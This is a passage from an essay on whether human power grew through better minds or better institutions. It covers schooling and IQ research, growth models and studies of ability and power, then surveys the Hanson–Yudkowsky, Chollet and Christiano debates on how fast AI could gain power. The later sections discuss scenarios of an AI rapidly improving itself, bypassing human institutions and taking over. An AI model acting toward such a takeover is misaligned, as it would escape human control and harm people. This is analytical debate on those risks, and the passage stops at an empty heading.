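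Researchers use birthdays to separate the effect of a year of school from that of a year of age. If the cut-off for starting school is 1 September, a child born on 31 August starts a year before one born the next day. They are almost the same age and neither chose their birthday, so a large gap in their scores probably comes from the extra year of school. Researchers estimate how scores rise with age within each school year, then look for a jump at the cut-off. One such study, of more than 12,000 Israeli children, found that a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age.

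The 5.2-point figure is the least useful for judging how well adults think, because it comes from children of about ten and many of their tests covered reading, arithmetic or science. On the other tests, the gain was 3.8 points. In the studies of changes in the law, however, people in their seventies showed about as large a gain as teenagers.

Nobody knows whether the gains from each year of school add up. If each year added 3 points, ten years would add 30, but later years may add less than earlier ones. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no rigorous study of this question.

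### What rose?

A higher score doesn't always mean more of the ability a test is supposed to measure. Suppose a vocabulary test from 1954 asks about the parts of a typewriter. A teenager today might know as many words as a teenager did then but score lower because some of the tested words have gone out of use. The test would then lack *measurement invariance*, the property that people with the same ability can expect the same score whatever year they were born.

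Researchers can check whether general ability has risen by comparing gains on different parts of a test. If people with higher general ability do better on shapes, words and sums by about the same amount, a rise in general ability should raise all three scores by similar amounts. If people gain 8 points on shapes, 1 on words and none on sums, something more specific must have changed, such as practice with puzzles.

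In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) ran this check on five tests from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. None was fully invariant, so the gains could not have come only from a rise in the broad abilities the tests were designed to measure.

The Norwegian army has used the same test since 1954, and its results show a similar problem. According to Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, scores rose until 1993 mainly because men did better on puzzles in which they complete a pattern of figures. The later fall came mainly from words and arithmetic. Neither trend reflects a clear change in general ability. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions the test's outdated vocabulary and young men's reliance on machines for calculation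 as likely reasons for the fall.

The newest worldwide results are consistent with this. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis from the University of Vienna with data up to 2025, covers more than 30 abilities. The yearly change ranges from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 0.30, and the paper warns that shifts in what the tests measure make many of the trends hard to interpret.

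Schooling doesn't fully explain this pattern. The largest gains of the 20th century were on fluid tests, which need little outside knowledge. But *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (Carlsson, Dahl and Rooth, 2012) found that extra school days did not raise young Swedish men's scores on such tests. The Swedish army assigned test dates more or less at random, so some men spent more days at school before their test than others. Ten extra days raised scores for vocabulary and technical knowledge by 1 percent of a standard deviation, or about 2.7 IQ points for a school year of 180 days. The men were near the end of their schooling, though, and earlier years may do more for reasoning. In the law-change studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined, fluid scores rose by about 2.3 points per year of school.

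An improvement in one kind of thinking can still be valuable. Someone who learns to read a circuit diagram may be no cleverer in general, but can now repair a radio.

### Luria's peasants

Flynn came to think that modern people had learned to look at the world through "scientific spectacles". A child today, asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, would probably say that both are mammals. Flynn thought a child in 1900 might have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits, which is true but would get no marks on a test.

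His main historical evidence came from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who interviewed villagers in Uzbekistan in 1931 and 1932. Luria showed them pictures of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which did not belong. People who have been to school usually remove the log, because the others are tools. An illiterate peasant named Rakmat insisted on keeping all four, because a saw and a hatchet are no use without wood. When he was told that another man had grouped the three tools together, Rakmat replied that the man probably had plenty of firewood.

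Only one of 26 illiterate peasants from remote villages consistently sorted such things by category, while all 12 young people with a year or two of schooling did. Luria also told villagers that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Some answered that they had never been there and couldn't say. Luria concluded that schooling and collective farming had given people a new ability to reason from abstract categories.

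That conclusion goes too far, because people may decline to do something they can do. In Liberia, researchers asked Kpelle farmers to sort food and tools. The farmers put a knife with an orange because the knife cuts the orange, and said a wise man would do it that way. When a researcher asked how a fool would do it, they sorted everything into categories. The man who won't discuss bears he hasn't seen is also reasoning logically, from the rule that people should speak only about what they know.

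Luria's groups differed in more than schooling. The young people were more used to officials and their questions. The government was forcing peasants onto collective farms at the time, so villagers had good reason to be wary of educated strangers from Moscow.

Later research suggests that school teaches people to accept an artificial problem on its own terms. In 2005 Maria Dias and colleagues reported that unschooled adults in Brazil reasoned better from unfamiliar statements when the researchers set the problem on another planet. In Liberia, Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai, some of whom learn a local script at home. Knowing the script made little difference to how people sorted objects or solved logic problems, while schooling made them better at explaining their answers. So Luria was probably right that school changes how people approach such questions, but wrong to treat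 the change as a new ability to reason logically. The habit is still useful, because a judge, an engineer or a chemist often has to work out what follows from a rule in a new case.

### Numerals and letters as tools

Some skills let people do things they couldn't do from memory alone. The language of the Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, has no words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues laid out a row of objects and asked Pirahã adults to put down the same number of balloons. They did this almost perfectly while they could see the row, but made mistakes with larger numbers once the researchers hid it. They could see that two quantities matched, but had no words to help them remember the exact number.

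Written numerals extend this further. To multiply 37 by 48, a pupil needs only the products of single digits and a rule for keeping the results in columns:

37 × 48 = (37 × 40) + (37 × 8) = 1,480 + 296 = 1,776

Roman numerals have no columns for units, tens and hundreds, so people who used them usually calculated on a counting board. Indian mathematicians had developed the decimal system by about the 7th century, and it reached Europe through the Islamic world. A ten-year-old can now use it to do sums that were once work for specialists.

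Learning to read also changes the brain. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned adults in Brazil and Portugal. Part of the visual system responded much more strongly to writing in people who could read, including those who had learned as adults, than in people who had never learned.

### Too late for most of the growth

These findings make the contrast between minds and institutions less clear. If a school makes its pupils better at reasoning, and they go on to design better engines, both the school and their reasoning helped to increase human power. Inborn ability stayed the same, but intelligence as a whole did not, so the gain can't all be credited to institutions. Economists face a similar problem when they try to separate the effect of a country's laws from that of its people's education.

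Mass schooling came too late to explain most of the growth of human power. In 1820, only about one in eight adults worldwide could read. Humanity's energy use has doubled 14 or 15 times since the early Holocene, and about 10 of those doublings came before 1850, when most people had never been to school.

Training a few people may have mattered much earlier. The scribes of Mesopotamia practised arithmetic on clay tablets, and a city of 40,000 needed only a small number of them to run its stores. The English mechanics who built the first textile machines gained much of their skill outside school, as apprentices. No one tested either group, so we can't say how much their training improved their thinking.

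Schooling had more chance to contribute after 1850, when energy use grew another 22-fold and industry needed millions of people who could read instructions and calculate. But test scores are a poor guide to how much it contributed. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested whether the points people gain from schooling are themselves a cause of better work or health. In Norway, output per person kept growing for years after the army's test scores began to fall.

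## Does a constant brain show that intelligence matters little?

A constant brain doesn't show that intelligence matters little. If inborn ability stayed about the same for ten thousand years, it can't explain why human power grew. But the growth may still have depended on that ability, and greater ability might have produced much more growth. Nobody can tell how much more from the Holocene alone, because no population with much better or worse brains lived through it.

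Suppose a courier drives the same van for ten years while her deliveries rise from 20 a day to 100. Better roads and more customers on each street can explain the rise, but the van can't, because it hasn't changed. She would still deliver hardly anything without it. A van twice the size would help her a lot if she fills hers every morning and not at all if she sets out with it half empty, but her delivery totals don't show which she does.

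Medical researchers face the same problem. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, pointed out that if everyone in a population is equally exposed to a cause of disease, comparing its members won't reveal that cause. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, gives the example of a population in which everyone has smoked equally. Smoking might cause most of the lung cancer there, but it would not explain why one person fell ill and another did not. To see its effect, researchers would need a second population that smoked less, and no such comparison population exists for human intelligence in the Holocene.

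### A growth equation with a term for quality

Kremer's model combines people's abilities and institutions in a single number for inventiveness. Separating them gives:

new knowledge per year = I × N × q × Aᵇ

N is the number of people, q is the average quality of their minds, A is the stock of knowledge, and I is how well institutions connect people and let them use one another's ideas. Quality here means the number of ideas a person would contribute in given circumstances, so doubling q doubles that number, however many IQ points that would take.

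The exponent b describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If b is above 0, old ideas help people find new ones, as calculus helped physicists. If b is below 0, each new idea takes more work because people have already found the easiest ones. Kremer's model sets b at 1, which means that a fixed number of people increases knowledge by the same percentage every year. At any lower value, keeping that growth rate steady takes more and more people.

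First, suppose that q and I stay fixed while population grows 2,000-fold, roughly as it has since the early Holocene. If knowledge grows 1,000-fold and b is 0.5, people end up adding 2,000 × √1,000, or about 63,000, times as much knowledge each year as they did at the start, although their minds are no better. The compounding reading therefore predicts enormous growth even with a constant brain.

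We now double q at the start and keep the same population history. In each row of the table, knowledge starts at 1 unit, and I is a constant set so that ordinary minds reach 1,000 units.

| b | Effect of existing knowledge | Final knowledge, ordinary minds | Final knowledge, q doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps in full proportion | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | Helps, but less than in proportion | 1,000 | 3,900 |
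| 0 | Makes no difference | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| −1 | Makes each new idea harder to find | 1,000 | 1,400 |

The same growth under ordinary minds is thus compatible with better minds bringing either a thousandfold gain or one of only 40 percent. In principle, the timing of growth could help show which value of b is right, but nobody has measured the stock of knowledge in 5000 BCE.

Even an exact value of b would not be enough, because the equation assumes that doubling quality doubles the number of ideas. A more general version replaces q with qᵏ, so that quality has no effect if k is 0, while doubling it produces 32 times as many ideas if k is 5. But if q was 1 throughout the Holocene, qᵏ was also 1 for every value of k, so all these versions predict the same history and the effect of quality is statistically unidentified. The modest rise in genetic scores for test performance doesn't solve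 this, since nobody knows how it affected people's abilities, and population, knowledge and institutions were changing at the same time.

The table also understates what better minds might have done before 1800, when improved technology mostly fed more people, who then had more ideas. Suppose that population adjusts to technology at once and that institutions stay the same. Doubling q would then make people add to knowledge twice as fast at every stage, halving the time needed to reach any given level, whatever the value of b. Starting in 10,000 BCE, people would have reached the technology of 1800 by about 4100 BCE. That is surely too fast, because even a cleverer farmer can select seed from only one wheat harvest a year.

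### Are new ideas getting harder to find?

Research in modern economies suggests that b is below 1. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort is rising in many industries while each researcher contributes less to growth. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years, for example, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

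Part of the decline may be due to a fall in researchers' average ability. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) uses an equation much like the one above, with the number of researchers in place of N. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, largely because many more people go to college. If the ablest people were already becoming researchers, this expansion must have lowered the average. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. When such models account for this fall, they predict long-run growth 1.85 times as high, because less of the slowdown is then due to ideas getting harder to find.

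Ekerdt and Wu's study is a rare attempt to measure the quality term when it changes, but the evidence is indirect. They infer ability from earnings and assume that differences in ability caused all of the growth in pay inequality among graduates. In a 2026 appendix, they add that patents by more recent inventors receive fewer citations, though they accept that differences in experience could explain this.

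Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, question whether there is any decline. American firms now obtain more patents for a given amount of research, while the part of their growth that patents don't explain has fallen. But a patent today may contain a smaller idea than a patent in 1980, so counting patents can't determine the value of b either.

If b is below 1, a single improvement in quality raises growth only temporarily. In the long run, knowledge grows at the rate of population growth divided by (1 − b). If population grows by 1 percent a year and b is 0.5, knowledge grows by 2 percent a year. Doubling q speeds up growth for a while and eventually leaves people with about four times as much knowledge as they would otherwise have had, but growth returns to 2 percent. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same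 conclusion about research efficiency. Growth would stay higher only if quality kept rising, which would have the same effect as faster growth in the number of researchers.

### Ability and power within societies

Average ability hardly changed over the Holocene, but ability differs between individuals, so we can ask whether abler people gain more power. Sweden has unusually good evidence because its army tested nearly every young man at about 18, before their careers began.

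Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the cognitive test and interview scores of 1.3 million men with their later jobs. About 26,000 had become chief executives. The median head of a large company had scored higher than 83 percent of men on the cognitive test and higher than 92 percent in the interview, which assessed traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

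Those scores are good but not extraordinary. Fewer than a fifth of the heads of large companies were in the top 5 percent for cognitive ability. When Adams and colleagues combined the two scores with height, which also predicts who becomes a chief executive, more than 60,000 men ranked above the median head of a large company. The three traits together explained about 7 percent of the variation in the size of chief executives' companies and about 9 percent of the variation in their pay.

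Politicians show a similar pattern. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) used the same army tests and found that Swedish mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament 0.84 above, or at about the 80th percentile. Elected politicians also scored well above their siblings, so family background can't explain most of their advantage. But doctors had higher cognitive scores than politicians.

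In these studies, cognitive ability helps people reach powerful positions, but only modestly. The studies can't show whether ability makes much difference once someone is in power, because parties and company boards choose whom to promote. Hereditary monarchy is a better test, since the heir took the throne whether or not he was able.

In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied 339 monarchs of 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. They used ratings of each monarch's ability by Frederick Adams Woods, an early 20th-century historian. Woods might have rated rulers as able because their states did well, so Ottinger and Voigtländer used only the differences in ability that inbreeding predicted. Royals often married relatives without knowing the harm this could do. Carlos II of Spain was the son of an uncle and his niece, but earlier marriages between relatives had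 left him as inbred as a child of siblings.

Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that a monarch one standard deviation abler gained 16 percent more territory and 14 percent more urban population during a reign. Where parliaments or other bodies substantially limited the monarch's power, ability made almost no difference. They found signs that inbreeding also affected rulers' emotional stability, so intelligence may not account for the whole effect. Most of the territory came from neighbours, so an abler king did not necessarily make Europe as a whole more powerful. Still, this is the clearest evidence that one person's ability can change how powerful a state is, and that the size of the effect depends on the state's institutions.

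### The limits of comparing people

A figure such as 7 percent of the variation does not show that ability is unimportant, because a cause that nearly everyone shares, such as having a human brain, explains little of the difference between people. In a study of British civil servants that Marmot describes, age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7 percent of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, yet 95 percent of those deaths were among smokers. Most smokers died of something else, so smoking was a poor predictor of who would die of lung cancer, even though it caused most of those deaths. *Epidemiology in a changing world* gives an example in which, as smoking becomes more common, the share of lung cancer cases it causes rises from 82 to 89 percent, while the share of variation it explains falls from 8.4 to 2.0 percent.

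Rose also distinguished the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's rate of disease. In the same way, the reasons that one Swede becomes powerful may differ from the reasons that Sweden is powerful. If everyone in Sweden became twice as able, the Swedish parliament would still have 349 members, but the country might have far better laws and machines. Measures of personal success also leave out most of what inventors contribute, since inventors keep so little of the value of their inventions.

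The range of human ability is narrow, too. Merchants who walk at 6 kilometres an hour probably earn little more than those who walk at 5, but railways can still do a lot for trade. Abilities far beyond the human range might likewise make it possible to do things that no person can. The effect of greater ability could also level off, because a doctor who thinks ten times as fast must still wait just as long for a blood test. Comparing Swedish managers can't show which is more likely.

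### Stranded explorers

The best argument for the decoupling reading is that clever people achieve little without inherited knowledge. Henrich illustrates this in *The Secret of Our Success* with European explorers who ran out of supplies in places where local people lived well.

In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a kind of fern. The explorers worked out how to find and grind nardoo themselves, but they didn't know the whole method of preparing it. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha's method largely prevented this. The men ate large amounts of nardoo and still wasted away, probably in part because of the enzyme. Burke and Wills died, and King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

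Two Arctic expeditions provide a rough comparison. John Franklin's expedition of 129 men became trapped in the ice near King William Island in 1846, and all of them died. The Norwegian Roald Amundsen and six companions spent two winters on the same island from 1903. They learned from the Netsilik Inuit how to dress in furs and travel with dogs, and all seven were alive when they sailed on in 1905. Part of the difference was due to luck and numbers, since the island could not have fed 129 newcomers however much they knew.

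These cases show how much A matters, and that one lifetime is too short to rebuild it. But they don't show that q matters little. Franklin's men and Amundsen's had similar brains but different knowledge, so comparing them holds intelligence constant, as it was during the Holocene. Amundsen's men also had to be able to learn what the Netsilik taught them, which no chimpanzee could have done. Defenders of the decoupling reading therefore have to accept that inherited knowledge is useful only to minds that can absorb it, and that a constant brain doesn't show that greater intelligence would have little effect.

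### Minds that build institutions

The strongest support for the compounding reading comes from comparing people with other social animals. Human minds invented courts, currencies and schools, and no other species has built anything like them, although many have had far more time. Ants have lived in organised colonies for over 100 million years, and some have farmed fungus for tens of millions. Roughly 20 quadrillion ants are alive, or about 2.5 million for every person. In the equation, ants have an enormous N but a q close to zero, so they produce almost no new knowledge.

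But comparisons with animals don't show which part of intelligence matters. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning by watching someone else. Adults would have beaten the apes at everything, partly because of what they had learned from other people. If the main difference is the ability to learn from others, getting better at solving problems alone might add less to human power than the gap between people and chimpanzees suggests.

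Defenders of the compounding reading also have to make concessions. People much like us lived for tens of thousands of years without farms or states, so human intelligence was not enough. Some of the institutions that made people powerful arose without anyone designing them. Adam Smith argued, for example, that nobody planned the division of labour. And even if it took human minds to invent institutions, better minds would not necessarily invent better ones. The two Koreas ended up with very different institutions even though their people were equally able.

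## What does this history imply about how quickly AI could gain power?

The history of human power gives good reason to expect a delay between an AI system solving a problem and anyone gaining power from it, because putting inventions to use has always depended on factories, laws and habits. But this doesn't show that AI will gain power slowly, because many past delays came from human limits that software doesn't share, such as the roughly twenty years it takes to raise and educate a worker. Forecasters have argued since 2008 about which delays would remain.

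### Content or design

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated on their shared blog how quickly AI could gain power. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign its own mind might go from insignificant to unstoppable within days. He complained that Hanson's economic models treated AI minds as sealed boxes, much like human minds but cheaper and more numerous. Hanson replied in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (2008) that economic models are so simple that they hardly distinguish AIs from people. He accepted that AIs could copy themselves, run at different speeds and even trade parts of their minds. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how easily anyone could improve those parts, and how much the improvements would add.

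Hanson expected no sudden leap because he thought most power lies in accumulated "content", meaning the innovations in living cells, in minds, and in the habits of hunting, farming and industry. Most of these innovations are small and separate, and competition has sorted the good ones from the bad. A mind that learned twice as well as a person still wouldn't know how to smelt steel, price insurance or run a hospital, but thousands of organisations do. It would gain more by trading with those organisations than by rediscovering everything, so they would grow richer too, and power would spread across the economy.

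Yudkowsky put more weight on the design of the mind that searches for new designs. According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, he reasoned that natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. People make up a tiny share of the living matter on Earth, so their advantage must come from searching more efficiently rather than from having more resources. An AI that improved its own way of searching could open a similar gap between itself and people. Hanson described Yudkowsky as imagining an AI that reinvents everything from scratch and needs no human culture, but Yudkowsky denied that this was his view.

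Hanson also objected to the size of the leap. He guessed that an AI starting with little power would have to double its capability about sixty times in roughly a week, or once every three hours, to take over the world. Humanity's energy use has doubled only 14 or 15 times since the early Holocene. Capability and energy are different quantities, but the comparison shows how far Yudkowsky's scenario departs from the historical record. According to Sotala, Hanson put the chance of such a sudden rise by a single AI below 1 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

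Hanson expected AI to develop quickly by ordinary standards. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes Hanson's forecast that the next great economic transition would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to month. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson based this forecast on earlier transitions, including the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He later added that those three seemed to come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations, and that each spread its gains more evenly than the last.

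Three cases are too few to establish a rule. Yudkowsky also pointed out that forecasters extrapolate from different past trends. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, used the steady improvement of computer chips and reached a different answer. But Yudkowsky's alternative relied on even fewer events, mainly the origin of life and the origin of human minds, and researchers know much less about either than about the spread of farming.

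### How to divide the credit

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also discusses how much of humanity's power comes from better brains, a question central to the whole argument from history. People have been to the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but besides having better brains, people are far more numerous and can pass on what they learn. The more of our success we attribute to numbers and writing, the less we should expect from a brain better than ours.

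Yudkowsky also set out the case against his own forecast. The ability to build on other people's knowledge may be a threshold that a species crosses only once, as Vinding later argued too. Going from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating a little could then matter far more than going from a little to a lot. Under suitable assumptions, a thousand individuals who share 1 percent of what they learn would outdo a hundred million who share nothing. But a hundred million who share 1 percent would outdo a thousand who share everything.

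He replied that people may have only just crossed the threshold. They can't copy a skill from one head to another or make a thousand Einsteins who read one another's thoughts. He also asked why printing seemed to bring such large gains if speech and writing had already provided most of the benefit. Printing is weak evidence for this, since China had it for centuries without industrialising. Yudkowsky conceded that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

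Hanson later read the research on what makes humans unusual. According to AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he concluded that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain rather than a new design. This fits his view that progress consists of many small steps. But it also gives Yudkowsky some support, because if modest changes to an ape's brain could lead to cities and rockets, modest changes to an AI might have very large effects.

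Yudkowsky thought better minds would add more than extra minds. His example was a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and a "World Team" on the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

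The game shows that adding people to a group may help little if they can only talk and vote. It is weaker evidence about individual intelligence, because Kasparov had learned from trainers and generations of published games. Chess is also something one person can do alone. Organising many people brings much larger gains in work like designing and building an airliner, which nobody could do alone, however gifted.

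### Chollet's claim about civilisation

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written by Yudkowsky, quotes most of it. Chollet argued that intelligence lies mainly in civilisation's books, tools and institutions, and that each brain is only one part of that system. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have learned a language with perhaps 5,000 words, never seen writing and met few hard problems. Chollet thought an AI with a superhuman brain would likewise achieve little more than its surroundings allowed. He expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI over a long period, but thought no single AI could then do the same alone.

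Jebari and Lundborg (2018) make a similar case in *The intelligence explosion revisited*. They separate intelligence from *techne*, the ability to solve problems with tools and other aids. Human intelligence has hardly changed over history, while techne has improved enormously and varies more between people. They conclude that machines would overtake human techne gradually, so human organisations could keep control of them. Their argument relies partly on a history in which the brain stayed much the same, and that history can't show what a much better brain would do.

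Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that civilisation had no outside teacher, so all its knowledge came from human brains interacting with the world. He compared this to AlphaGo Zero, a program that in 2017 learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed the knowledge that human players had built up over many centuries. Yudkowsky saw no reason why a more general AI could not do the same with scientific reasoning.

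Go is an unusually favourable case. Its rules are exact, a computer can play a game in almost no time, and it is always clear who won. A chemist or a general has to wait longer for results. But Yudkowsky was right that even if a mind must learn from its surroundings, as Chollet argued, it doesn't follow that it must learn slowly.

Chollet also claimed that all this self-improvement had brought only "measurably linear progress". That is wrong for world output and energy use, which have both grown faster than exponentially over the long run. His claim fits recent science better, since far more researchers seem to produce discoveries at about the same rate as before. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about science, but blamed human bureaucracy and expected a single well-designed mind to avoid the problem.

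### How much does faster thinking help?

Chollet argued that if one part of a system improves rapidly, other parts will hold it back. One can work out how much. Suppose that a research project spends a share w of its time waiting for things that thought can't hurry, such as a crop to grow or a part to arrive, and the rest thinking. If thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

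1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

The table shows the result when thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast.

| Share of time spent waiting | How much faster the project goes |
|---|---|
| 2% | 48 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 20% | 5 times |
| 50% | 2 times |

Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast, assuming they chose quicker experiments. This implies that waiting would take only about 2 percent of the time the work takes now. He had also noticed in 2013 that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep. If instruments were holding the work back, someone would keep them running, as astronomers do with large telescopes. So in most fields, thinking takes up more of the researchers' time than their equipment does. Particle physics is an exception, and physicists who thought faster would mostly spend longer waiting for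 the next accelerator.

The share of time spent waiting isn't fixed either. A fast thinker has a strong reason to look for faster instruments or ways to do without an experiment. But research is only part of gaining power. After a laboratory has designed an engine, someone still has to build factories, train mechanics and persuade customers, and much of that time is spent waiting.

### Christiano and the gradual case

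According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the case for gradual change from Hanson. Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be scanned copies of human brains, but machine learning advanced much faster than brain scanning. Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" therefore argued for gradual change on the assumption that people would train AI systems instead.

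Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent in recent decades, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than the industrial revolution. He expected a slow takeoff mainly because he thought a slightly worse AI would come before any extremely powerful one and would already have changed the world a great deal.

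Christiano argued that AI should improve more steadily than our ancestors' abilities did. Apes only slightly different from us built almost nothing, which seems to show that small changes can cause a sudden jump in power. But evolution did not select for technology. Skill at science or at passing on knowledge hardly affected whether chimpanzees survived, so simple changes that would have improved both could go millions of years without appearing. AI companies try to make every new system more useful, so they should find such changes early.

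Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the essay online. Yudkowsky thought that Christiano had confused having most of the technology with having most of the effect. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10 percent of the human impact on the world. The first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but it produced hardly any power until it succeeded.

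Yudkowsky also accepted that institutions slow things down. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and regulators and factories took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He therefore expected world output to stay close to its usual trend until some AI could bypass human institutions altogether. This makes his forecast hard to test in advance, because slow economic effects would fit both the view that AI will spread slowly and his view that a takeover would come suddenly.

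In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo found Christiano's point about evolution plausible but not fully convincing. He objected that small gains in ability can make culture much more useful. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the first mistake comes on average at the tenth copy. At 95 percent, it comes at the twentieth. Ngo also doubted that people would always notice simple ways to improve AI, since the field neglected neural networks for years after an influential book criticised them in 1969. He put the chance that researchers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement at only 30 percent. He called his estimates very rough, and they moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

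### The jump that AI may already have made

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, gives a different reason not to expect AI to repeat the human jump. He describes two kinds of learning in our ancestors. Natural selection slowly changed the brains that infants were born with. Each person then learned much faster during their lifetime, but nearly all of that knowledge was lost when they died. Once people could teach their children well enough for knowledge to build up, each generation no longer had to start from scratch, and human power grew at the speed of cultural change rather than genetic change.

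On Pope's account, AI developers have no such waste to eliminate, because a language model learns from a vast store of human writing and its developers keep what it has learned. Humans became so powerful by gaining a new way to pass on knowledge, and AI training already has a way to do this. AI could still improve quickly, but the human case gives no reason to expect one sudden leap of the same kind.

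AI developers discard more than this suggests. A participant in the online discussion *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* observes that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing earlier ones, which would surprise anyone who shared Hanson's picture of steadily accumulating content. The participant does agree with Hanson about the value of human content, because the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating human experts. Both observations fit Pope's argument if knowledge builds up in the training data, as human knowledge does in books, while each new model starts from scratch, like a newborn.

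The AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. Humans invented language, farming, mathematics and industry without outside instruction, so a population of human minds can go from almost no knowledge to a modern economy on its own. Byrnes sees no reason why machine minds could not do the same, and much faster. He expects this of a future kind of AI that learns more like a brain does, not of language models, which learned from what people had already worked out.

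Byrnes is right that history proves such a rise in power possible, but it provides much less evidence about how fast it could happen. The human rise took tens of thousands of years and billions of people, who tested their ideas by planting, sailing and fighting. Machine minds could certainly think faster, but they would have to test many of their ideas in the same physical world.

### AI as a normal technology

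Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed recent case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI's effects depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little from their distant ancestors in biology but have vastly more knowledge and better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI will make people more powerful, as earlier technologies did, and that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI.

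They also expect the large economic effects to take decades, because a new method has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity is their main example. American factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station. Owners had to redesign whole factories around production lines and hire and train workers differently. The same may be true of AI. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

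Progress is slower still in work where mistakes can do serious harm. One company's program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developers' tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which comes too late for an early warning. The chess program AlphaZero needed only hours of practice against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar cycle, because crashing is too dangerous a way to learn.

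These examples are persuasive about past tools, which couldn't make decisions. The argument that AI will make people more powerful assumes that people will keep making the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a human partner can now hardly do better than follow the machine's advice. They think few other important tasks are like chess, and they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about how many tasks resemble chess, a company that let AI make most of its decisions could outcompete one that didn't.

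Scott Alexander and several co-authors argued in a reply, "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025), that AI was already spreading faster than Narayanan and Kapoor allowed, because individual doctors, lawyers and programmers could start using a chatbot without waiting for their employers to reorganise. They also thought that AI could take over much of the work of improving AI. The history of electricity can't show how fast this would happen, because electric motors never designed better electric motors.

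On research, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers have long used AI to build AI, and they expect AI's share of the work to grow gradually. They add that the number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, but that researchers tend to crowd around a few popular ideas, so more work doesn't always mean more progress. They argue more broadly that even unlimited progress in methods would not change the world until people used those methods. This holds as long as AI needs people's cooperation to have an effect, which Yudkowsky doubts.

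### Societies of machines

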